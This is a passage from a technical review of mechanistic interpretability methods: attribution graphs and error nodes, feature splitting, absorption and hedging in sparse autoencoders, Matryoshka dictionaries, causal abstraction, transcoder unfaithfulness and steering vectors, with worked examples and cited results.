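Frozen attention patterns bring back omitted detail less visibly, because the original model computes them from the full residual stream, including everything the features fail to reproduce. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The graph correctly traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this omission makes some of their graphs essentially useless.

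Normalisation also depends on what the dictionary omits, because it divides an activation by a measure of its overall size. Suppose an activation is $(3, 4)$, where the first number is the value of a feature in the dictionary and the second is the value of a feature missing from it. The activation's length is 5, so dividing by the length changes the first feature's value to $0.6$. A calculation from that feature alone would divide by 3 and get 1. Fixing the divisor at 5 gives the right answer, but requires measuring the full activation first.

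### Are error nodes an honest record?

A defender of attribution graphs can reply that error nodes at least show where an explanation is incomplete, and that a graph without them would look more complete than it is. A partly closed description can still be useful, since a researcher can follow the paths that run through features and test them experimentally. Ameisen and colleagues say they found interesting mechanisms in their examples despite the error nodes.

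Two scores measure how much of each graph the errors account for. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that does not come from error nodes, with more influential nodes given more weight. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. If every node got 80% of its input from features or tokens, completeness would be 0.8, but only 64% of the influence along two-step paths would trace back to the prompt, and 41% along four-step paths.

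This helps explain why shorter paths matter. On one example prompt, cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness, 0.80 and 0.78, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement scores of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, although its transcoders explain only 70% to 80% of the variance. Scores from different models and prompts are not strictly comparable. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses stricter versions of these scores that count only features grouped by concept.

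High scores still do not show that the missing part is unimportant. A small error node may supply the input that lifts a feature over its threshold, and errors can be largest where an explanation is most needed. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

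Experiments that delete the errors show that some circuits rely on them heavily. Shi and colleagues review work by Marks and colleagues, who found circuits of roughly 100 SAE features that explain most of a small model's ability to match verbs to their subjects. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

The blog post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* found the same in Gemma 2 2B, on a task where the model has to choose a plural verb after phrases such as "the girls that the assistants hate". Deleting residual-stream errors did far more damage than deleting the errors of MLP and attention outputs. This is plausible because an error in the residual stream can include information from every earlier layer, whereas an error in one block's output affects only that block's contribution.

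The post also shows that an average can overstate how well a circuit works. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes appeared to account for 83% of the model's performance, relative to a baseline with every node set to its average value. Some individual scores were extreme because the model had low confidence in its answer, which made the score's denominator close to zero. When the researchers kept only the prompts with high model confidence, the figure fell to 53%. The circuit worked well on about half of those prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

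Error nodes therefore show how much is missing on a given prompt, but not what is missing. An attribution graph can be evidence that certain features contributed to an output, but not that nothing else mattered, and it can't predict the output of a new prompt without another run of the original model. The blog post suggests that some residual-stream errors contain partly formed features, which several layers build up before any dictionary can detect them. If so, some of the missing information would be intermediate results, which dictionaries trained separately on each layer could easily miss.

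## Feature splitting, feature absorption and the choice of dictionary

Dictionaries can differ in how they divide up an activation as well as in how much of it they leave out. Two dictionaries with equally small reconstruction errors may contain quite different features, and the rules that link those features to the next layer's features will then differ too.

### One feature becomes several

Bricken and colleagues noticed feature splitting, the replacement of one feature by several narrower ones, when they trained dictionaries of increasing size on the same small language model. The smallest, with 512 features, had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three, and one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three in the 4,096-feature dictionary, one fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits.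 The third seemed to follow no rule until the team decoded the strings and found that it responded to those containing ordinary text.

The narrower features also made different predictions. The model's vocabulary joins neighbouring digits into one token, so in base64 text a token made of digits is never followed by another digit. The digit feature therefore scored digits much lower as the next token than the letter feature did.

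Splitting changes the rules between features, but it doesn't always change how well they predict. Suppose the letter feature has strength $a$, the digit feature has strength $b$, and the single feature in the smaller dictionary has strength $a + b$. If a later feature responds to base64 in general and equals $a + b$, the smaller dictionary predicts it perfectly with one connection instead of two, so the dictionaries differ only in resolution. But if a later feature equals $a$ alone, because it helps to predict digits, the merged strength can't determine it. A merged strength of 3 could mean that $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 0, or the reverse. The merged feature loses predictive power here, as in a failure of lumpability, because the merged states lead to different futures. Another feature in the smaller dictionary, such as one for digits in any context, might supply the missing information.

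The size of the next layer's dictionary also matters. A coarse dictionary there may have no feature for "a digit comes next", so the current features would not have to predict one. Enlarging both dictionaries adds information to predict from but also finer detail to predict, so closure error could rise or fall.

Bricken and colleagues found that features both split and merged between a smaller dictionary and a larger one, so splitting doesn't produce a neat tree, and adding up narrow features will not always recover a broad one. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise. For example, one small dictionary has a feature for the word "the" in mathematical prose, and a larger one has a feature for "the" in text about machine learning, which predicts words like "dataset" and "classifier".

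### General features with holes

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a more troublesome kind of splitting by studying spelling, where the right answer is always known. They gave the language model Gemma-2-2B a few words with their first letters, followed by a word whose first letter it had to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses one direction in the residual stream at that last word. They then searched published dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features for the feature that best matched each probe. None of the dictionaries classified first letters as well as the probes.

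One feature at layer 3 appeared to mean "starts with S". It fired on most words that begin with S but not on "short", where a feature for the word "short" fired instead and had absorbed the information about the first letter. The direction of the "short" feature overlapped with the probe's only about a fifth as much as the main feature's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Removing it reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other feature. When the team first removed the part of the feature along the probe's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect.

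Ordinary splitting is easier to deal with than absorption. At layer 0, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words starting with a capital L and a lowercase l. A rule about the letter L has to mention both features, but they have clear meanings and are easy to find. With absorption, a researcher can't tell from a "starts with S" feature that "short" is an exception.

To count such cases, the team first identified each letter's main features, allowing for splits. They added features one at a time to a classifier and kept each one that raised the classifier's F1 score, a combined measure of false alarms and misses, by more than 0.03. They then collected the words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of these features fired. For each word, they estimated how removing each active feature would affect the correct letter's logit, compared with the average for the other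 letters. They counted an absorption if the most influential feature had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeded the next most influential feature's by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) used the same method and reported an absorption rate of 0.49 for a Gemma-2-2B dictionary of 65,536 features, with an average of 40 active.

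The method probably undercounts absorption, because it misses cases where the general feature still fires weakly or where several specific features together take its place. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, by which point attention has moved the first-letter information to another token. But spelling may be unusually prone to absorption, because every feature for a particular word implies a first letter, so the rates for other concepts could be lower.

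### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Absorption lets a dictionary use fewer features without making its reconstructions worse. Let $s$ and $t$ be perpendicular unit vectors, where $s$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ is the direction for whatever else distinguishes the word "short". The activation for "sun" is $s$ (ignoring its other features), and the activation for "short" is $s + t$.

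| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of feature 1 | $s$ | $s$ |
| Direction of feature 2 | $t$ | $s + t$ |
| Active on "sun" | 1 | 1 |
| Active on "short" | 1 and 2 | 2 only |
| Reconstruction of "sun" | $s$ | $s$ |
| Reconstruction of "short" | $s + t$ | $s + t$ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly, but the second needs only one active feature for "short".

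Chanin and colleagues prove that training can reach the second dictionary by small steps, each of which lowers the loss. Let $\delta$ run from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption, and set

$$z_1 = \text{ReLU}\big((s - \delta t)\cdot x\big), \quad z_2 = \text{ReLU}(t \cdot x), \quad d_1 = s, \quad d_2 = t + \delta s .$$

For "short", the strengths are $z_1 = 1 - \delta$ and $z_2 = 1$, and the reconstruction is

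$$(1-\delta)\,s + (t + \delta s) = s + t .$$

The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, and the total strength that the L1 penalty applies to is $2 - \delta$. For "sun", the strengths are 1 and 0 for every $\delta$. If "short" makes up a share $p$ of the text, increasing $\delta$ therefore lowers the average penalty in proportion to $p$ without making the reconstruction worse.

In the proof, the second direction can grow longer as it absorbs the first. Many dictionaries keep every direction at length 1, so feature 2 would have to fire at $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, to reconstruct "short". That is less than 2, so absorption still lowers the penalty. In a TopK dictionary, which has no penalty, full absorption frees one of the $K$ places for another feature.

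This works because "short" never occurs without "starts with S". If $t$ could occur alone, feature 2 would wrongly add $s$ to the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with a toy dictionary of four features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only with another. When the specific feature occurred with the general one 95% of the time, absorption was partial, and the general feature fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present.

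### What absorption does to a rule

Suppose the next layer has a feature for "the answer is S" that copies the "starts with S" property. Without absorption, this next feature equals $z_1$. With full absorption, it equals $z_1 + z_2$, plus another term for every further word with its own absorbing feature. The complete list of features still determines the next layer because the reconstruction is perfect, but the rule that uses $z_1$ alone now has exceptions. Someone tracking only the "starts with S" feature would see the next feature fire on "short" and would have to examine the "short" feature or the activation itself to find out why.

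The exceptions can cause large prediction errors. Suppose 5% of words begin with S. The best rule that uses only the general feature leaves about 50% of the next feature's variance unexplained if the general feature misses 49% of these words, and about 5% if it misses 5%. In both cases, a rule with enough extra terms has no error.

Absorption can also destroy information. In another toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the general property while the specific one stayed at 1. The dictionary feature for the general property worked as a correction. It fired at 0.22 when the property's true strength was 1, at 0.12 when the strength was 0.9, and not at all when it was 0.75. The dictionary feature for the specific property hardly changed, from 1.27 to 1.26. Below a strength of about 0.75, further changes in the general property would barely affect the dictionary's features,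 so no rule based on those features could predict a next layer that responds to the changes.

### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether larger dictionaries only refine smaller ones, in which case a researcher could treat the largest as the most complete. They used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. They inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching, and measured the reconstruction error. The error falls if the new feature carries information that the small dictionary lacked, and rises if the small dictionary already represented that information, because the reconstruction then counts it twice.

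Testing every combination would take too long, so the team used cosine similarity as a guide. For the GPT-2 dictionaries, a feature counted as new if its similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were new compared with the smallest. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary's reconstructions were considerably worse on text where it was active. The remaining features represented the same information as existing ones, usually more sparsely. Replacing the existing features with these reduced both the average error and the average number of active features.

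Some features in the larger dictionary each resembled several in the smaller one, which suggests that they were combinations. Leask and colleagues illustrate why training for sparsity favours combinations with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, needs two features to represent a blue square, while a dictionary of nine can have one for each coloured shape and needs only one. With the larger dictionary, a rule about blue things would have to list blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles separately.

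To look for combinations, the team trained a second dictionary on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary instead of on activations. This meta-dictionary had 2,304 entries and used about four of them for each feature. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. Given the descriptions of a feature's entries, a language model picked the correct feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

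These results count against the conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would recover the network's basic features, because widening a dictionary seems to add combinations as well as new information. But the meta-dictionary explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein feature and others like it may contain something their parts don't. The network might also use some combinations as units, and splitting those would make its rules longer.

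### Dictionaries trained from different seeds

Even dictionaries of the same size can contain different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. They matched the features one to one, maximising the average similarity. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

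Two dictionaries of 32,768 features, trained with different random seeds on an MLP of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two of about 131,000 features for an MLP of Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine seeds for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had clear meanings, so each run missed interpretable features that another run found. Longer training and replacing TopK with an L1 penalty both increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it.

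The features that differ between dictionaries may be less important than those that recur. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, and most features reappeared either in nearly all runs or in almost none. Removing features that reappeared in at least 95% of runs damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable features, which reappeared in at most 5%. The researchers removed more of the unstable features to compensate for their firing less often. Unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

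The unstable features changed from seed to seed, but together they spanned much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. A rule about their combined contribution might therefore carry over to another seed even if a rule about one of them did not.

More than one dictionary can be closed. An activation on a plane has the same future whether a researcher describes it by horizontal and vertical coordinates or by two other axes. But the equations look different, and a rule that is short in one pair of dictionaries may be long in another.

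### Curved structures covered by many features

Some of this variety may come from structures that are not single directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B represents days, years, colours, temperatures and similar concepts. The activations for each concept lay near a curved, low-dimensional surface, or manifold. When the team moved an activation from the centre of one value's activations towards the centre of another's, such as from Wednesday's to Thursday's, the model's output changed smoothly.

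A small fixed group of features could describe such a surface by acting as coordinates for the space around it, or each feature could cover one patch of the surface, which is called tiling. Sparsity tends to favour tiling. For example, suppose four features point right, up, left and down from the centre of a circle of radius 1. If two neighbouring features can fire together, they reproduce every point exactly, but their combined strength averages 1.27. If only one feature can fire at each point, four features leave 18% of the squared length unexplained, eight leave 5%, and 24 leave 0.6%, with a strength close to 1. In experiments on a circle, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that dictionaries of 4, 8 and 24 features could slightly lower their total loss by tiling, and it warns that they may do so instead of learning rarer features.

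Tiling affects closure by making rules longer, and it can also lose information. If a layer turned each day into the next by rotating a circle, two coordinates would need one rotation rule, but seven day features would need seven separate rules. With one active feature per point, activations 20° to either side of a tile's centre give that feature the same strength, so the features can't predict the next layer's state if it differs between those two activations. Adding tiles reduces this error but makes the rule longer.

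Bhalla and colleagues found that real dictionaries do something in between. They trained five kinds of dictionary on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, and all of them spread each surface over more features than it has dimensions, with considerable redundancy. When representing calendar years, most dictionaries had some features that fired on years ending in a particular digit and others that carried information about the decade. They suggest that this redundancy could explain part of the disagreement between dictionaries trained with different seeds, since many different sets of features cover the same surface equally well.

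### Matryoshka dictionaries and hedging

The best-tested remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka dictionary, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues train several dictionaries at once, each containing all the features of the smaller ones. The loss adds up their reconstruction errors:

$$\sum_{m} \Big\| x - b - \sum_{i \le m} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\|^2 ,$$

where $b$ is a constant offset and $m$ takes the values 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 in their main experiment. If "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 features and "short" is not, the smallest dictionary can reconstruct the S in "short" only if the general feature fires. A hole in that feature therefore raises the loss.

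On Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active features, the results were as follows:

| | Ordinary dictionary | Matryoshka dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training the nested dictionary took about 50% longer. With more active features, the model's prediction loss was about the same for both kinds of dictionary. For a rule about first letters, the nested dictionary seems the better choice, since it removes most of the exceptions with only a small rise in reconstruction error. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee the same features across training runs or levels of sparsity.

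Nesting also worsens a problem that Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) demonstrate in *Feature Hedging*, where a dictionary with too few features mixes correlated properties together. In their simplest example, the dictionary has only one feature, a general property is present 25% of the time, and a specific property accompanies it in a fifth of those cases. If the feature represents the general property alone, it misses the specific one, and the average squared error is 0.05. Tilting the feature's direction so that it contains about a quarter as much of the specific property as of the general one lowers the error to 0.038. The trained dictionary tilted by about this much, and a stronger sparsity penalty didn't prevent it.

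Hedging may be worse for closure than full absorption. An absorbed property is still present in the features, so a longer rule can recover it. In hedging, the dictionary has no separate feature for the specific property, so when strengths vary, a slightly higher reading could mean either more of the general property or the presence of the specific one. Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but worsens absorption.

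To measure hedging in language models, the team added 64 features to a trained dictionary, continued training, and checked how far the old directions shifted along the new ones. They tested dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 features and found some hedging in all of them. Hedging is worse in the inner levels of a Matryoshka dictionary because those levels are narrow dictionaries. Giving them less weight in the loss let hedging and absorption partly cancel. On Gemma-2-2B, making each level's weight about 0.75 times that of the next larger level gave better results on several tests than either ordinary or standard Matryoshka dictionaries. Both problems remained, and the team doesn't expect one setting to work for every feature.

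Newer methods try to build in the hierarchy more directly. *Tree SAE* (2026) aims to learn general and specific features as a hierarchy. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to the usual sparsity objective, which treats each activation separately. It adds a penalty for inconsistency across activations and reports much less of both problems, with reconstruction as good as leading alternatives.

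*HiPACE* (2026) calculates when it is cheaper to represent a family of related concepts by one shared feature than by a feature for each. Suppose $k$ members of the family are active, each with its own detail of size $\alpha$. One shared feature saves $k - 1$ active features but loses detail worth $k\alpha^2$ in squared error, so it is cheaper if the sparsity weight $\lambda$ exceeds

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

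With two active members and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5. *HiPACE* calls this absorption too, although here the general feature displaces the specific ones. The calculation applies to an idealised source of data.

Testing any remedy is hard because nobody knows a language model's true features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) offers large artificial data sets with known features, including correlated and hierarchical ones. It found that when features varied more in strength, every type of dictionary recovered their directions better but detected less accurately when they were active.

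### Several dictionaries, each at its own resolution

Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose likewise regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide activation space rather than a list of the features a model uses.

On this view, no single dictionary is correct, just as no single scale is correct for a map and no single filter width is correct for a simulation of turbulence. Closure would make this view more specific. A dictionary would be valid at its own resolution if its features predicted the next layer's features at a similar resolution. Two dictionaries would be compatible if the coarse features, and the rule that predicts their next state, could be derived from the fine ones. An absorbed feature fails as a coarse description on its own, even if the full dictionary is closed, because its next state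 depends on words that only the finer features identify.

Matryoshka dictionaries could be used to test closure directly. A researcher could train one at each of two neighbouring layers, predict the first 2,048 features at the later layer from the first 2,048 at the earlier layer, and measure how much the prediction improves when the earlier layer's other 63,488 features are added as inputs. A small improvement would mean that the coarse level is nearly closed relative to the fine one. Bussmann and colleagues measured reconstruction, prediction loss and the quality of individual features, but did not run this test.

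## Whether interventions on features do what the feature-level rule predicts

A rule can predict the next layer's features because two features usually occur together, and then fail when someone changes one of them by hand. Droste and colleagues' experiment gives an idea of how often this might happen. They took triples in which two features together predicted a third on ordinary text, and removed one of the two. The third feature changed by at least two standard deviations in only about 15% of these triples. That is a strict threshold, and many of the other triples may have weaker causal links, but good prediction did not guarantee a strong effect.

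### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose basing mechanistic interpretability on the theory of when a simple causal model matches a more detailed one. They treat the network and the proposed explanation as causal models, which are sets of variables with a function that computes each variable from others. Intervening on a variable means replacing its function with a chosen value and recomputing everything that depends on it.

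Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network and $\mathcal{H}$ the simpler model. A map $\tau$ translates the network's states into states of the simpler model, and a map $\omega$ does the same for interventions. The simpler model is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention $i$ in a chosen set,

$$\tau\big(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \text{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big),$$

where Run gives the values of all the variables after the intervention. This is the two-route test with interventions added. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the simpler model.

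Here is a simplified version of an example that Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. A network receives two pairs of binary digits, $(x_1, x_2)$ and $(x_3, x_4)$. It should answer yes if both pairs match or both differ, and no otherwise. The proposed algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second pair matches, and compares the two results. The network's first layer has four neurons,

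$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \text{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3),$$

and its output is $y = |h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4|$, where 0 means yes.

An interchange intervention runs the network on one input, called the base, but gives some of its variables the values they have on another input, called the source. Suppose the base consists of the pairs $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so $y = 1$ and the answer is no. In the source, the first pair is $(1,0)$, which gives $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$. Copying these values into the base run gives $y = |1 - 1| = 0$, so the answer becomes yes. The algorithm also gives yes, because setting its first comparison to "different" makes it equal to the second.

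Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. With 16 possible inputs, there are 256 combinations of base and source, and the accuracy here is 100%. If we wrongly assume that $h_1$ alone holds the result of the first comparison and copy only $h_1$, the accuracy falls to about 66% (168 of the 256 cases), partly because $h_1$ stays at zero when the pair is $(0,1)$. Ordinary accuracy would not expose this mistake, because the network and the algorithm agree on all 16 inputs regardless of which neurons are assigned to the first comparison.

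Trained networks are rarely this neatly organized. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that in a network trained on a version of this task, no group of neurons matched the algorithm's variables. Researchers found a match by rotating the layer's coordinates, swapping some of the new coordinates and rotating back. This method, called a distributed interchange intervention, is close to editing a feature because both change the activation along chosen directions.

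### Closure under intervention

For a dictionary, an activation is the decoded features plus the reconstruction error, $x = D(z) + r$. Suppose an experimenter changes the feature strengths from $z$ to $\tilde z$ and leaves $r$ alone. For the features to be causally closed under a set of such edits, the rule $G$ has to satisfy

$$E'\big(F(D(\tilde z) + r)\big) = G(\tilde z)$$

for every edit in the set. If $\tilde z = z$, this is the original two-route test. Editing makes the test harder because it can pair feature strengths with an error that never accompanies them on ordinary text. A rule that works only because $r$ normally varies with $z$ may then fail.

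Suppose a dictionary recovers 80% of a feature's true strength and the layer doubles the true strength. If the true strength is 5, the recovered strength is 4, the error is 1 and the next value is 10. The rule "multiply the recovered strength by 2.5" is exact on every ordinary input. But if someone raises the recovered strength to 8 and leaves the error at 1, the activation is 9 and the next value is 18, whereas the rule predicts 20.

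But the encoder would output 7.2 for the edited activation, and 2.5 times 7.2 is 18. So whether the rule has failed depends on what it means to set the feature to 8. In causal abstraction, $\omega$ specifies which edit counts as setting the feature to 8, so researchers who disagree about an edit can at least see where they differ.

Superposition makes it harder to edit one feature at a time. In the pentagon example, adding one unit of feature 1 raises the raw readings of its two neighbours by 0.309 each. Geiger and colleagues' exact definitions avoid this problem by using invertible maps to variables that an experimenter can set separately. No such map exists for 131,072 feature strengths in 4,096 dimensions, so causal abstraction can apply only approximately to such a dictionary.

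### A transcoder with the wrong mechanism

A transcoder can reproduce a block's outputs on its training data by a different mechanism from the block's own. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a block that takes the absolute value of each number in its input:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Each number in the training data was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. The transcoder learned almost exactly the two functions in the formula for each number.

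Olah then added a repeated input, $p$, which made up 5% of the data and had a 1 in its first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a feature that fired on $p$ and produced the output for $p$ all at once:

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b).$$

The block has no special mechanism for $p$. The features that normally handled the first three numbers also stopped firing on $p$. The sparsity penalty encouraged this change, as in feature absorption, because $p$ now needed one active feature instead of three. How far the transcoder memorised $p$ depended on the product of $p$'s frequency and the penalty's strength.

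A version with invented weights shows how the transcoder would mispredict an intervention. The block copies its input when none of the numbers are negative. Suppose the transcoder's memorised feature is $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, which it adds to all three outputs. Its feature for the first number is $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_3)$, and the other two follow the same pattern. This transcoder is exact on $p$ and whenever only one of the three numbers is active. But changing the first number in $p$ from 1 to 0 changes the block's output from $(1,1,1)$ to $(0,1,1)$ and the transcoder's to $(0, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The transcoder's second and third outputs depend on the first input, while the block's do not.

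The transcoder is trained on the block's entire input and output, so hidden variables do not cause this failure. A rule fitted to ordinary activations may not hold for edited ones, so Rosas and colleagues' caution about reading causal closure as a claim about interventions matters even when researchers can record every activation.

Olah tried to correct the transcoder by also penalising differences between its Jacobian and the block's. This removed the memorised feature, although the features for the three numbers remained slightly distorted. Olah notes that a transcoder could satisfy this penalty with features that barely activate but have large slopes. Olah expects superposition to add many small slopes to a real block's Jacobian, and thinks a transcoder should not have to match them. Leaving them out may make the transcoder's features easier to read, but a rule for the network's actual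 next state would still need any small slopes that affect it.

Olah describes these findings as preliminary and notes that ordinary transcoders can go wrong only in limited ways. Each one must predict the true output of a single block, like a sorting program that must match another program's memory after every step. Cross-layer transcoders are less constrained. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model of logical operations, that they can replace a chain of steps with a sum of one-step circuits that produces the same behaviour.

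Suppose a network computes $u$, which is on only when $a$ and $b$ are on, and uses it to compute $v$, which is on only when $u$ and $c$ are on. A replacement could compute $v$ directly from $a$, $b$ and $c$ and be right on every input. But when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all on, switching off $u$ turns off $v$ in the network and leaves it on in the replacement.

### One steering vector for four tasks

A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If features are directions whose strengths add, a larger dose of a steering vector should produce more of the same property, and the sum of two vectors should combine their effects. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that neither prediction has to hold in common language models. One vector, added at four different strengths, steered a model for four different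 tasks, including writing with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered for a different task, but their sum steered for an unrelated third task.

A few thresholds are enough to make an effect appear at only one range of strengths. Let $\alpha$ be the strength of the added vector, and suppose three neurons together produce

$$\text{ReLU}(\alpha - 1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(\alpha - 2) + \text{ReLU}(\alpha - 3).$$

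This is 0 up to $\alpha = 1$, rises to 1 at $\alpha = 2$, and is 0 again from $\alpha = 3$ on. Four such combinations with different thresholds could give one vector four separate effects.

Hewitt's results therefore count against any rule that assumes an edit's effect is proportional to its size, whatever its direction. A table of virtual weights that ignored thresholds would predict the effects of large edits poorly. But closure allows $G$ to be nonlinear, and a nonlinear rule could include effects that appear at some strengths and vanish at others. To test closure, one could encode the steered activations at each of the four strengths and check whether the resulting features predict the next layer's features.

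Hewitt also found these vectors by optimising them to behave in this way. Because the search covered thousands of dimensions, finding a vector with four effects is less surprising than finding ordinary dictionary features with four effects would be. The experiments show that such vectors exist, but not how common they are. The steered activations may also be unlike any that text produces.

Hewitt anticipates the objection that the optimised vectors are unnatural. He sees no reason to consider vectors from SAEs, or from differences between average activations, more natural, and adds that optimised vectors steer better. Critics who rely on naturalness should define it and show that the definition excludes these counterexamples. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

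This is a good reply to the claim that directions in general correspond to concepts. It is a weaker reply to a claim about a particular dictionary, because the dictionary specifies its directions in advance and researchers can test them. Still, a rule that holds only for the listed directions could fail when an unusual input moves the activation along another one.

Successful steering is also weak evidence of which features a model uses. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, broke steering vectors for 950 concepts into SAE features at five layers of an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. The features for the intended concept appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. Gaps in the dictionaries may account for some of these failures. Caution is also warranted because many different vectors have indistinguishable effects on behaviour (*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors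 in Large Language Models*, 2026). If a direction has no effect on later layers, for example, adding any amount of it to a steering vector doesn't change the model's behaviour.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

Intervention tests can also be too easy to pass if researchers may choose any map between the network and the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted invertible maps, any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it when tested with interchange interventions. The result requires a network large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order and a countable set of possible inputs, such as strings of text.

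The theorem works because of two further assumptions. First, different inputs must give different activations at every layer, so each activation identifies its input. A sufficiently complicated map can then compute any variable of the algorithm from the activation, even if the network never computes that variable. Second, every output must be reachable from some activation at each layer, so after a swap the map can produce an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires.

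Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps. In one task, a model reads a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a drink to" and should continue with "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order of the names. With reversible neural networks as maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on Pythia models that had random weights and could not do the task. With linear maps, accuracy on the 410-million-parameter model came close to 100% only when the model was fully trained.

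Intervention tests are thus easy to pass if the map can be arbitrarily complex, just as prediction is easy with a lookup table. SAEs and transcoders already limit the map's complexity, because they read and write features with linear functions and simple thresholds. But relying on this limit means assuming that networks store information in roughly that form, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

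A linear map can miss a real mechanism. For example, Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and its magnitude to store the symbol's position. They knew of no pretrained large language model in which researchers had found a nonlinear representation of a causal variable, so using only linear maps may be reasonable in practice.

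Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and argue that a useful explanation also has to generalise. If a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, the same algorithm should predict what the child does with arrows. Similarly, a map fitted to one set of inputs should still work on another. Sutter and colleagues agree that their theorem does not guarantee this, and describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting.

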